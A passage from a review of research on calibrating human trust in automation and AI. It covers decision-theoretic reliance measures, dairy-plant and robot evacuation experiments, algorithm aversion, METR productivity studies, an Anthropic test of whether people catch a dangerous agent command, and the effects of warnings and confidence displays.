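Other details of the design also affected the gap. Participants with greater privacy concerns received a higher initial trust score because the calculation did not reverse-score the privacy items. The observer lowered M before the participant had seen the faulty answer, so the log could record overtrust that the participant had not yet had a chance to correct. In one legal session, this raised the gap to 0.384, and it shrank at the next step, after the participant had rated the answer. The thresholds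 also did not work as intended. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold, but the gap exceeded it least often, at 64% of steps compared with 82% in finance, because the gaps in the legal sessions happened to be smaller.

Ding and colleagues conclude that a gap between two estimates shows that they disagree but not which is wrong. They propose that future versions keep the evidence behind each estimate and act on that evidence. Their study is too small to establish much about users, but it demonstrates well how a simple formula can produce confident labels from estimates that nobody has shown to be comparable.

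Some researchers do not estimate trustworthiness. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 711 people about facial recognition by police and 227 about biometric payments. The police systems scan people without requiring them to do anything. Respondents watched a short video, completed a trust questionnaire and chose a phrase to describe their trust. The researchers used the phrases to divide questionnaire scores into bands, and suggest that people who choose "I trust it completely" may be overtrusting.

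This is a sensible warning sign, since few systems deserve complete trust. But the survey did not measure how well either system worked, so it cannot show that anyone overtrusted it. A moderate score could be too high for an unreliable system and too low for an excellent one. Beltrão and colleagues treat the bands as an initial guide that needs interpreting in context.

### When relying pays

A gap of a given size may be harmless or disastrous, depending on the stakes. Let p be the chance that a system succeeds, B the gain if it does, and C the loss if it fails, both compared with not relying on it. Relying then has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C. It pays when this is above zero, which happens when

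p > C / (B + C)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, a system is worth relying on when it works more than half the time. If a failure does nine times as much harm, the system must work more than 90% of the time, and if a failure does 999 times as much, more than 99.9%. A car that handles 95% of situations could be well worth using if its failures are brief annoyances, but not if each one is a crash.

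Under this rule, Ben gains more than Anna from relying on the car, although her average expectation is exactly right and his is 20 points too low. Suppose a failure loses twice as much as a success gains (B = 1 and C = 2), so that the threshold is about 67%. Relying on the car is then worthwhile on clear roads, where it succeeds 95% of the time, but not in roadworks, where it succeeds 55% of the time. Anna expects 85% in both settings, so she relies on it in both. Ben expects 75% on clear roads and 35% in roadworks, so he relies on it only on clear roads. Over 100 situations, Anna gains 55 units and Ben gains about 64.

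If the harm from a failure is nine times the benefit of a success, the threshold rises to 90%. Neither driver then ever relies on the car, so both lose the benefit of using it on clear roads, where it is reliable enough. Anna's beliefs about the car are the same in both cases, but they lead to misuse when the stakes are lower and disuse when the stakes are higher.

The formula also does not specify whose gains and losses count. A driver who enjoys resting while the car steers may give too little weight to the cyclist beside it. A threshold based only on the driver's interests could be far too low for people in a passive role, such as the cyclist, who may be harmed by a failure without sharing in the gains.

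### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

Researchers who study AI advice often call reliance appropriate if people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition fails to separate how much people rely on the AI from how well they choose when to rely on it, and that it can lead to contradictory conclusions. In some experiments, people with an AI adviser do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they rely on it too little. Yet most of these people's mistakes may come from accepting bad advice, which suggests they rely on it too much.

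Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They exclude cases where the two recommendations agree, since nobody can tell which one the person followed. They then compare people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and makes the best use of it.

To illustrate the method, suppose a loan officer's first judgment differs from an AI's on 100 applications. Each application is either sound or unsound, so whenever the AI is wrong, the officer's first judgment was right. The AI is right on 90% of the 60 routine applications and 20% of the 40 unusual ones. The officer follows the AI on 50 of the routine applications and 20 of the unusual ones.

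| How the officer decides | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the first judgment | 38 |
| Always follows the AI | 62 |
| Follows the AI in 50 routine and 20 unusual cases (actual behaviour) | 66 |
| Follows the AI in 70 cases, chosen as well as possible | 80 |
| Follows the AI in the 60 routine cases only | 86 |

Guo and colleagues call the score of the better fixed policy, 62, the rational baseline, and the best attainable score, 86, the rational benchmark. The difference of 24 is the most that combining the officer's judgment with the AI's could add. The officer scores 66, which is better than either fixed policy but gains only 4 of the possible 24.

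The officer over-relies on the AI, with a reliance level of 70% when the ideal is 60%. Someone with the same reliance level could still have made 80 correct decisions by choosing well when to follow the AI. Over-reliance therefore accounts for only 6 of the lost correct decisions, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 14 are discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. They express both as fractions of the 24, here 25% and about 58%. An officer who followed the AI in exactly 60 cases picked at random would have no reliance loss but would make only about 52 correct decisions. That officer would resemble Anna, who has the right average but no resolution.

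This changes what a designer should try to fix. Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments with participants in a reactive role. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. They relied on the AI somewhat too much, and the original researchers suspected this was why explanations had not improved their results. Guo and colleagues found that over-reliance caused little of the loss in performance and that most of it came from relying on the AI for the wrong questions, so lowering everyone's trust would not have helped much. In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so consistently better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by combining their judgments.

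The method needs more data than most experiments collect, including each person's own answer before they see the AI's. Its benchmark is also hard to estimate. If every case is unique, an ideal decision-maker fitted to the results can get every answer right, which makes real people seem worse at telling good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound. They also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and it supported the same conclusions.

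### Decisions without a known right answer

All these measures depend on a known standard of success. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have extended them to decisions where nobody knows what counts as success. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which it is. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker relied on a correct answer, but this does not establish that the decision was good. Waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or phoning a more experienced hiker might all have been better.

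Benk and Sokol identify three assumptions behind calibration. The first is that the right answer is known. This is true of a path's length, but nobody at the fork could have known which path would lead to an injury. The second is that the benchmark is stable, although an AI may change the preferences and goals by which its user judges it. The third is that the decision frame is fixed, meaning that the options, objectives and possible consequences are settled and the user only accepts or rejects a recommendation.

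These assumptions hold in what decision theorists call small worlds, where people can list the possible outcomes and know or can find out their probabilities. In large worlds, some outcomes or even options are unknowable. Benk and Sokol note that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply expected utility there. They also point out that delegating to an AI is one of several ways to manage uncertainty. A person could instead follow a rule, rely on a routine or proceed in small steps. An AI might help them choose between these strategies or work out what they want.

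One reply is that calibration only needs a better formal basis, such as the one Guo and colleagues provide. Benk and Sokol answer that this framework assumes known payoffs and an optimal benchmark, so it works only once someone has settled what the problem is. Jessica Hullman, one of Guo's co-authors, and two colleagues offer a second reply. They found that experiments on AI advice often don't fully specify the decision problem, and they would treat studies without a utility-based framework as mainly descriptive. Benk and Sokol welcome the finding but reject the conclusion because it would exclude the settings that interest them most. Hullman's point still has force, because researchers who can't say what a good outcome would be can describe what people did but have no basis for calling it overtrust.

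Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by whether it reflected the person's goals and used a suitable strategy, whatever the result. They admit that this alternative has difficulties, and they do not claim that trust is irrelevant. Most people would find it absurd to call a hiker's choice successful if the hiker ended up with a head injury, however sound the reasoning behind it.

The hiker is perhaps not their best example, because the terms they criticise can describe what went wrong. The hiker needed a safe route, and the tool could only find a short one. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the hiker trusted the tool to keep a contract it could not keep, which is an ordinary case of overtrust.

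The gap is harder to measure when the person's standards change. Suppose a nursing home resident gradually starts to prefer a care robot's company to that of her visitors, partly because of how it talks to her. Her trust rises, and by her new standards the robot deserves it, so a measurement taken after a year would show no gap. To see that something might be wrong, an evaluator would have to know what she wanted before the robot arrived and decide whether her earlier or later preferences should count.

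## Experiments on whether trust follows reliability

The gap between trust and trustworthiness is easiest to study when an experimenter controls how trustworthy the machine is. In the standard design, volunteers do a task with the help of a machine whose failure rate the experimenter sets. The volunteers rate their trust at intervals, and the experimenter records how often they follow the machine's advice or leave the machine in control. If two groups differ only in how reliable their machine is, any difference in trust beyond chance comes from reliability. The design therefore applies the causal test of warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues proposed.

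In a simple experiment, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested whether people's trust in an automated aid changed with its reliability. Participants had to identify a dominant colour, and the aid recommended an answer. The aid's reliability changed over the course of 300 trials.

Rare failures are hard to study in short experiments. If a machine fails once in 1,000 uses and each participant uses it 100 times, about 90% of participants will never see it fail. Experimenters who want to observe reactions to failure within a few hours usually have to make their machines fail much more often than a commercial product would, but people may respond differently when failures are rare.

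### The milk pasteurisation experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from a simulated dairy plant. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports experiments in which operators pumped raw milk through a heater. Milk that was too cool went through again, while overheated milk burned and was wasted. In the version that later researchers repeated, the operators were six male engineering students. Operators adjusted the heater by hand and could switch the pump to automatic. Their role was mainly reactive, because they supervised the pump and could take over at any time.

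The pump could have two kinds of fault. A control fault made it deliver a different flow from the one requested, and a display fault made it report the wrong flow. Each fault could be absent, constant or variable, which gave nine combinations. Trust depended mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was. It fell at any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components.

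Operators tended to use the automation when they trusted it and to work manually when they distrusted it. Muir and Moray also found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. This could make overtrust hard to correct, since an operator who stops watching the pump is less likely to see it fail.

John Lee and Neville Moray used a similar plant in 1992, in which participants could set each of two pumps and a heater to manual or automatic control. Trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, and partly recovered as participants gained experience of the fault. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) concludes more generally from this and later work that trust rises after successes and falls after failures, and that failures have the larger effect.

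People who react more strongly to failures than to successes don't necessarily undertrust a machine. Suppose each failure lowers trust three times as much as each success raises it. Trust in a machine that works 75% of the time will then stay level on average, because three successes cancel one failure. Trust in a machine that works 95% of the time will keep rising until it reaches its maximum, which may be higher than its reliability warrants.

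Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated Muir and Moray's experiment twice in Japan, first with 12 male students and then with 12 engineering students, half of them women. In both replications, variable display faults lowered trust, but control faults had no detectable effect on trust even though they affected performance. In the second replication, operators pasteurised about 90% of the milk when the pump responded accurately and about 84% when it had a constant control fault. Trust seems to have depended more on the pump's display than on how accurately the pump responded. But the samples were small, and Lee had chosen the size of the first to detect a different relationship, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect of control faults on trust.

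Operators' reliance on the automatic pump varied even more. Muir and Moray's operators used it 12% of the time, compared with 64% in Lee's first replication and 27% in the second. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the original study. That may explain part of the increase, but not why two groups of Japanese students tested a short time apart differed so much.

Operators' self-confidence may be part of the answer. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators tend to take manual control when their confidence in themselves exceeds their trust in the machine. In Lee's second replication, operators used the automatic pump about 25% of the time when they rated their self-confidence above their trust, and 36% when they rated it below. Lee warns that a few individuals may account for this difference, since each operator contributed several ratings.

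FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists the first replication of Muir and Moray's work as a failure. Muir and Moray had found that trust depended at first on faith that the machine would cope with future situations, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. The failure concerns the theory that trust develops in these stages, and it doesn't imply that people ignore how well a machine works.

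A 2021 meta-analysis of trust in robots by Hancock and colleagues, reported in Kalluri (2026), *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, found a correlation of 0.60 between a robot's performance and people's trust in it. The correlation was 0.45 for other attributes of the robot and 0.22 for people's own characteristics. Performance therefore accounts for about 36% of the variation in trust (0.60 squared), which is a lot for a single factor but leaves most of the variation to others. The correlation doesn't show that people trust robots by the right amount, because it could be just as high if everyone overtrusted them equally.

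### Following a robot that had just failed

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, an experiment in which people were just as likely to rely on a robot that had performed badly. Each of 26 participants first followed a robot guide in an ordinary navigation task, and the robot performed badly for half of them. Minutes later, the researchers simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and all 26 participants followed the robot guide to get out.

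The participants had a reactive role, deciding whether to accept the robot's guidance. The researchers then tried other kinds of failure in smaller exploratory studies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they could stop participants from following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it in the wrong direction, in some cases toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

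The researchers considered several explanations. Participants may have realised that there was no real danger, wanted to be polite to the robot, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. They were also mostly young university students, who may trust technology more than other people do. Only this last explanation clearly involves trust. Someone who followed the robot because they could tell the fire was fake may have judged the situation correctly.

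The sample was also too small to show that earlier failures never matter. If one in five people would refuse to follow a robot that had just performed badly, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about one time in 20. Because everyone in both groups followed the robot, the experiment couldn't detect a loss of trust too small to make people refuse. It shows that people can rely on a robot soon after watching it fail, but not how common this is in real emergencies.

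*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020), a later paper on the same problem, notes that researchers disagree about the role of performance. Some emphasise its effect on trust, while others find that people quickly come to overtrust automated systems.

### Algorithm aversion

Some people abandon a machine that is still their best option. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this behaviour in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants chose whether to base their earnings on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

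These participants were reactive too, although they chose between two forecasters rather than supervising one. They were right to learn from the model's mistakes, but when deciding which forecaster to trust, they gave too little weight to the other's mistakes. Suppose a model is badly wrong in 10 forecasts out of 100 and a person in 15. Someone who rejects the model for its 10 mistakes and relies on the person instead will get five more bad forecasts.

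People may also judge other people harshly after seeing them err. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, asked 157 participants to plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. Some saw the adviser overlook an invalid course choice. In some versions an AI caught the mistake, either when the adviser consulted it or through automatic monitoring, and in others the adviser had no AI. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

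Seeing a mistake lowered participants' trust in the adviser and their willingness to use that adviser again, but correcting the mistake didn't significantly raise trust in the AI. Participants had a passive role toward the AI, since they received advice it had helped to shape but never operated it. Kim and colleagues use "proactive" and "reactive" to describe how the AI became involved, not the participants' role. Because the AI never made a mistake, the experiment can't show whether people would have judged it more harshly than they judged the adviser. But the results suggest that people outside a system may blame whoever they deal with directly and give little credit to a machine that works in the background.

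Experience with chatbots produces more varied reactions. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Nearly all of them used such models, for tasks such as brainstorming and improving their writing. Of these users, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a significant one.

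People whose trust stayed the same may still have taken the evidence into account. One respondent had been "very skeptical from the beginning" and had little reason to become more so. Others seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination. Ryser and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of their trust and did not control how often the models failed, so the answers can't show how closely trust follows reliability.

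### Catching one dangerous command

AI agents make it practical to test how people respond to a rare failure in a system that mostly works. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, reports the largest such test. Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Under manual review, the agent asks for permission to run a command and the user approves or rejects it, a reactive role similar to the approver in Feng and colleagues' classification.

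Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

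Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. With such a large sample, chance is unlikely to have moved the overall figure by more than about two percentage points. The result fits the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for ordinary use, although most of those requests are probably safe.

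Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the vendor that ran the sessions worked for Anthropic. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code or on a real project. A professional might read a request more carefully if it could delete a customer's database. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and the study can't show which effect was stronger.

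Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% come from different people, and the study didn't observe anyone becoming less careful. Testers who approve requests without reading them probably get through more requests, so they may be more common among those who reached 50. Fatigue, habit and differences between testers could all have contributed to the decline over a session. Randomly placing each tester's dangerous command early or late, and counting those who left before reaching it, would help to separate these explanations.

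The published results also don't include how often testers rejected safe commands. A tester who rejected every request would catch every dangerous command but get no work done. Readers need the rejection rates for both safe and dangerous commands to tell how well the testers distinguished between them.

The study measured reliance, not trust, but growing trust would be a natural response to the agent's record. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. After 50 safe requests in a row, it gives a chance of about 1 in 52 that the next request is dangerous, so a tester who assumed that request was safe would probably be right.

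Whether to approve a command without reading it depends on the stakes. If reading takes ten seconds, skipping it saves a total of 510 seconds in the 51 cases out of 52 where the command is safe. Skipping is worthwhile only if the one dangerous command would waste less than about eight and a half minutes of work. In the test environment it wasted none, but on a real project it could waste days. Trust that sensibly follows an agent's record can therefore still lead to misuse when failures are rare and severe.

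### Misjudging whether AI saves time

METR, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether experienced programmers can tell if AI helps them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours on average. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

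The developers were in a proactive role. When AI was allowed, they chose whether to use it, which tools to use and what to ask for. Before the tasks, they predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

Experts were no better at predicting the effect of AI, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction in time and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers predicted fairly well how long individual tasks would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI.

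They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. So they could distrust a particular piece of code while overestimating how much the tool helped overall. One reason may be that nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so developers couldn't see how quickly the work would have gone without it. Some also found working with AI less tiring, and may have mistaken less effort for less time.

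Becker and colleagues looked for flaws in the experiment that might explain the slowdown. They labelled developers' activities in 143 hours of screen recordings and checked whether calculating the result in other ways changed it. The slowdown persisted, but the sample included only 16 people, who reported their own working times. The developers worked on large, mature projects they knew unusually well, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew better. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or to later AI.

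In February 2026, METR published early results from a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had returned from the first experiment now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result ruled out a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, wrongly states that the estimate for the original group was essentially unchanged, when it had moved from 19% more time to 18% less.

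Even these estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part for the same reason, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI than they had been in early 2025, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster.

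The METR experiments are therefore good evidence that experienced users can misjudge a tool, but not that AI still slows developers down or that people are still as overoptimistic. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR is cautious about such figures because of its earlier findings. Its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first experiment had been, though they may also have overcorrected. Without measured working times for the same people, we can't tell from the survey which group was closer to the truth.

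### Cues that change trust but not reliability

An experimenter can also keep the system's reliability the same and change only how it is presented. Any resulting change in trust is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. Lee describes a driving experiment of this kind by Moritz Körber and colleagues, in which introductory information either encouraged drivers to trust an automated car or did not. Drivers who were encouraged relied on the car more and paid less attention.

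Language models offer many more such cues, because they produce fluent explanations whether or not their answers are correct. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. When the answers came with the model's usual explanations, people tended to overestimate their accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

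The participants were reactive, since they judged answers that the model had already produced. A reader who relies on length may be applying a rule that works reasonably well with people, because someone who can explain an answer at length often knows more than someone who can't. The rule fails with a language model, which can produce a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

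Summarising other research on wording and format, Ryser and colleagues report that users tend to trust answers that include references, even irrelevant or invented ones, but lose trust if they check the references and find them inaccurate. Users also rate fluent, well-organised answers as more trustworthy whether or not the facts are right, and a confident tone can lead them to overestimate the model's competence. Because a confident tone, unlike a reference, gives users nothing to check, its effect may last until they happen to discover a mistake.

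The effect of a human-like manner on trust is less predictable. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* cites studies in which politeness, speech and human-like faces tended to increase trust in robots. But according to the research that Ryser and colleagues review, human-like features can lead to either overtrust or undertrust, depending on what users expect. For example, users might be disappointed when a friendly robot fails to understand a simple question, but forgive the same failure in a plain machine.

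In Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis, robots' attributes had a correlation of 0.45 with trust, but this doesn't establish how strongly misleading cues affect trust. Kalluri explains that these attributes include transparency and predictability as well as human-like features. People have good reason to trust a predictable robot more, so only part of the correlation reflects misleading cues. Experiments that change one cue at a time are better evidence, and researchers can also use them to test remedies, such as wording that reflects how likely an answer is to be correct.

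### Why some studies find overtrust and others undertrust

The timing of a failure explains some of the disagreement. Lee cites research by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in which an automated aid's early errors reduced both people's trust in it and their use of it. Later failures may reduce trust less if a machine has built up a good record. In a study of automated driving by Johannes Kraus and colleagues, trust dropped immediately after the car asked the driver to take over, but continued to grow with further trouble-free driving. In two other driving studies, trust recovered fully after a failure, unlike in Lee and Moray's plant, where the fault continued.

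In the evacuation study, participants' trust depended on whether the robot failed before or during the emergency. They may have treated its earlier mistakes as irrelevant to a different task. That could be a reasonable use of functional specificity if the robot had a separate system for emergencies, but participants had no evidence that it did.

People also can't lower their trust in response to a failure they don't notice. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the model make mistakes, and many then chose not to rely on it. Most of Anthropic's testers were shown a dangerous command but either didn't read it or didn't recognise the danger. METR's developers could see individual errors, but not the time they were losing. In Lee's replications, a faulty display reduced trust while a faulty pump did not. These results suggest that people tend to lower their trust when they can see failures,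 sometimes too far, and can go on trusting a system too much when its failures are hidden.

High stakes can make people more careful if they have time to check and an alternative. One respondent in Ryser and colleagues' study trusted a chatbot completely when an error would do no harm, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. In a fire, however, high stakes come with time pressure, and following a guide may seem safer than stopping to think. Laboratory studies are weak evidence about either situation because participants usually know they can't come to serious harm.

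A person's role affects what they can see and what alternatives they have. The dairy operators could check the pump at any time, so they had good opportunities to discover its faults, even if those who trusted it looked less often. They could also easily run it by hand. Anthropic's testers could only approve or reject each request, and rejecting one would have interrupted their work. METR's developers could stop using AI whenever they liked, but could not compare working with and without it on the same task. Kim and colleagues' students dealt only with the adviser, and it was the adviser they lost trust in.

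Role is the least well tested of these explanations. The studies differ in their tasks, machines and participants as well as in role, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of role. A direct test would give everyone the same machine with the same faults and randomly assign them to instruct it, supervise it or receive its results.

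## Experiments on correcting misplaced trust

Most remedies for misplaced trust give people more information about a system or more time to think about its advice. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses the term "assurance" for any property or behaviour of a system that raises or lowers a user's trust. Recent experiments mostly test assurances meant to stop people from accepting an AI's mistakes.

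Keeping people from being misled by an AI is too easy a goal on its own, since they could achieve it by ignoring the AI entirely. A better remedy improves resolution, so that people's reliance depends more on whether the advice is right.

### Relying less and relying better

Suppose people disagree with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 75 and the people on 25. Suppose also that a warning that the AI makes mistakes halves the rate at which people accept its wrong advice.

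| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 60 of 75 (80%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 of 25 (40%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Correct final answers | 60 + 15 = 75 | 45 + 20 = 65 |

The warning prevents 5 mistakes and causes 15. It makes people less willing to follow the AI but no better at judging its advice, since they follow right advice 40 percentage points more often than wrong advice in both columns. A researcher who counted only the wrong advice that people accepted would mistakenly call the warning a success.

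The warning could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. It would raise accuracy if the AI were wrong in more than half of the disagreements. Many experiments make the AI wrong about half the time. This gives researchers plenty of mistakes to study, but it makes a warning that discourages reliance on the AI seem less harmful than it would be with a more accurate system.

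To tell the two effects apart, researchers have to record separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) did this with 400 participants in a reactive role. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of items in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, a language model. One group received plain advice. The others received advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or an argument that left them to work out the answer it supported. The table gives the results for logic questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

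| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Participants followed wrong advice less often with all three interventions. With highlighting or an implicit answer, they also seemed to follow right advice less often, although those decreases could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved what Bo and colleagues call the appropriate reliance ratio, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice.

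This ratio can be misleading. In the warning example, it rises from 2 to 3 while accuracy falls. The reminder did better, since neither rate moved in the wrong direction, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from two logic questions, the effect did not appear in the jar task, and one significant result among so many comparisons could easily be due to chance. None of the interventions significantly changed the accuracy of participants' final answers to the logic questions.

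### Showing confidence and uncertainty

A confidence display can give people a reason to trust some answers more than others without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence, and so often lacked a better answer when the AI was probably wrong.

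*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also reports that hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept advice, but no more accurate. Hedging seems to work much like the warning in the example.

The level of detail in uncertainty information also matters, because a single answer from a language model may contain several claims, some more certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding whether to accept the answer.

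Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more. People without a display agreed with 83% of its right answers and 52% of its wrong ones. Those who saw the shading agreed with 89% and 57%, so the gap between agreement with right and wrong answers hardly changed. The diagram did not raise agreement, but people who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people without a display. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. None of the displays significantly improved accuracy.

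One likely reason is that the scores didn't reliably show whether the answers were true. The shading showed how likely the model was to choose each word, but a model may give low probability to the wording of a true statement and high probability to the wording of a false one. The other scores came from prompting the model to rate its own certainty. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers with good uncertainty scores because they wanted to reflect how such models behave in practice. The three displays also differed in visual design and in how their scores were calculated, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail.

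*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes research in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This is the reverse of the warning example. If people reject too much good advice, anything that makes them more willing to follow it can help, even a false statement. But trust gained this way is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

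### Learning from the system's mistakes

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence display if they find out when the system was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each make 50 judgments about whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour among moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was counted as right half the time, and participants learned the result immediately after each judgment.

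Participants in one group, whose AI was overconfident, judged 55% of its answers correctly in the first ten trials and accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they judged 87% correctly, accepting 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. Their resolution had therefore improved, meaning they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not merely more suspicious. They ended up as accurate as people whose AI was not overconfident.

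Li and Steyvers model this learning with an equation:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the confidence the AI states, and v is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right. Baseline trust is b, and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. Someone who took the AI's confidence at face value would have b = 0 and w = 1. The participants started with averages of about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. A person with those values would treat a stated confidence of 90% as 89%, but 50% as 65% and 10% as 29%, and so would mainly overtrust the AI's less confident answers. In the model, each surprise changes b and w a little, so a person can learn to trust the AI less in general and also to respond differently to its confidence.

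In another group, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of participants failed to learn this pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of those who failed ended up ignoring confidence. A confidence display can therefore be useful even if its numbers are too high or too low, as long as the AI is more likely to be right when its confidence is higher and people get feedback.

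Such good conditions for learning are rare outside a laboratory. The confidence scores in this experiment were so informative that an ideal judge could have been right 97% of the time, and feedback took seconds. Conditions were less favourable in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, where 418 people in the United Kingdom each judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Their calibration did not improve with experience. But the researchers did not reveal which predictions were correct, so participants could see signs of unreliability without ever having a mistake confirmed. Someone using a skin cancer app at home might have to wait weeks for a doctor's diagnosis to find out whether the app was right.

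### Telling users about limits beforehand

The skin cancer experiment also tested explaining the AI's limits in advance. One group saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction even though the skin had not changed. Four other groups received less information, such as only examples of confident or unconfident predictions. Disclosing the limits had no clear effect on overall trust once the researchers allowed for differences between participants. It had a small effect on judgments of individual predictions, but only in some analyses.

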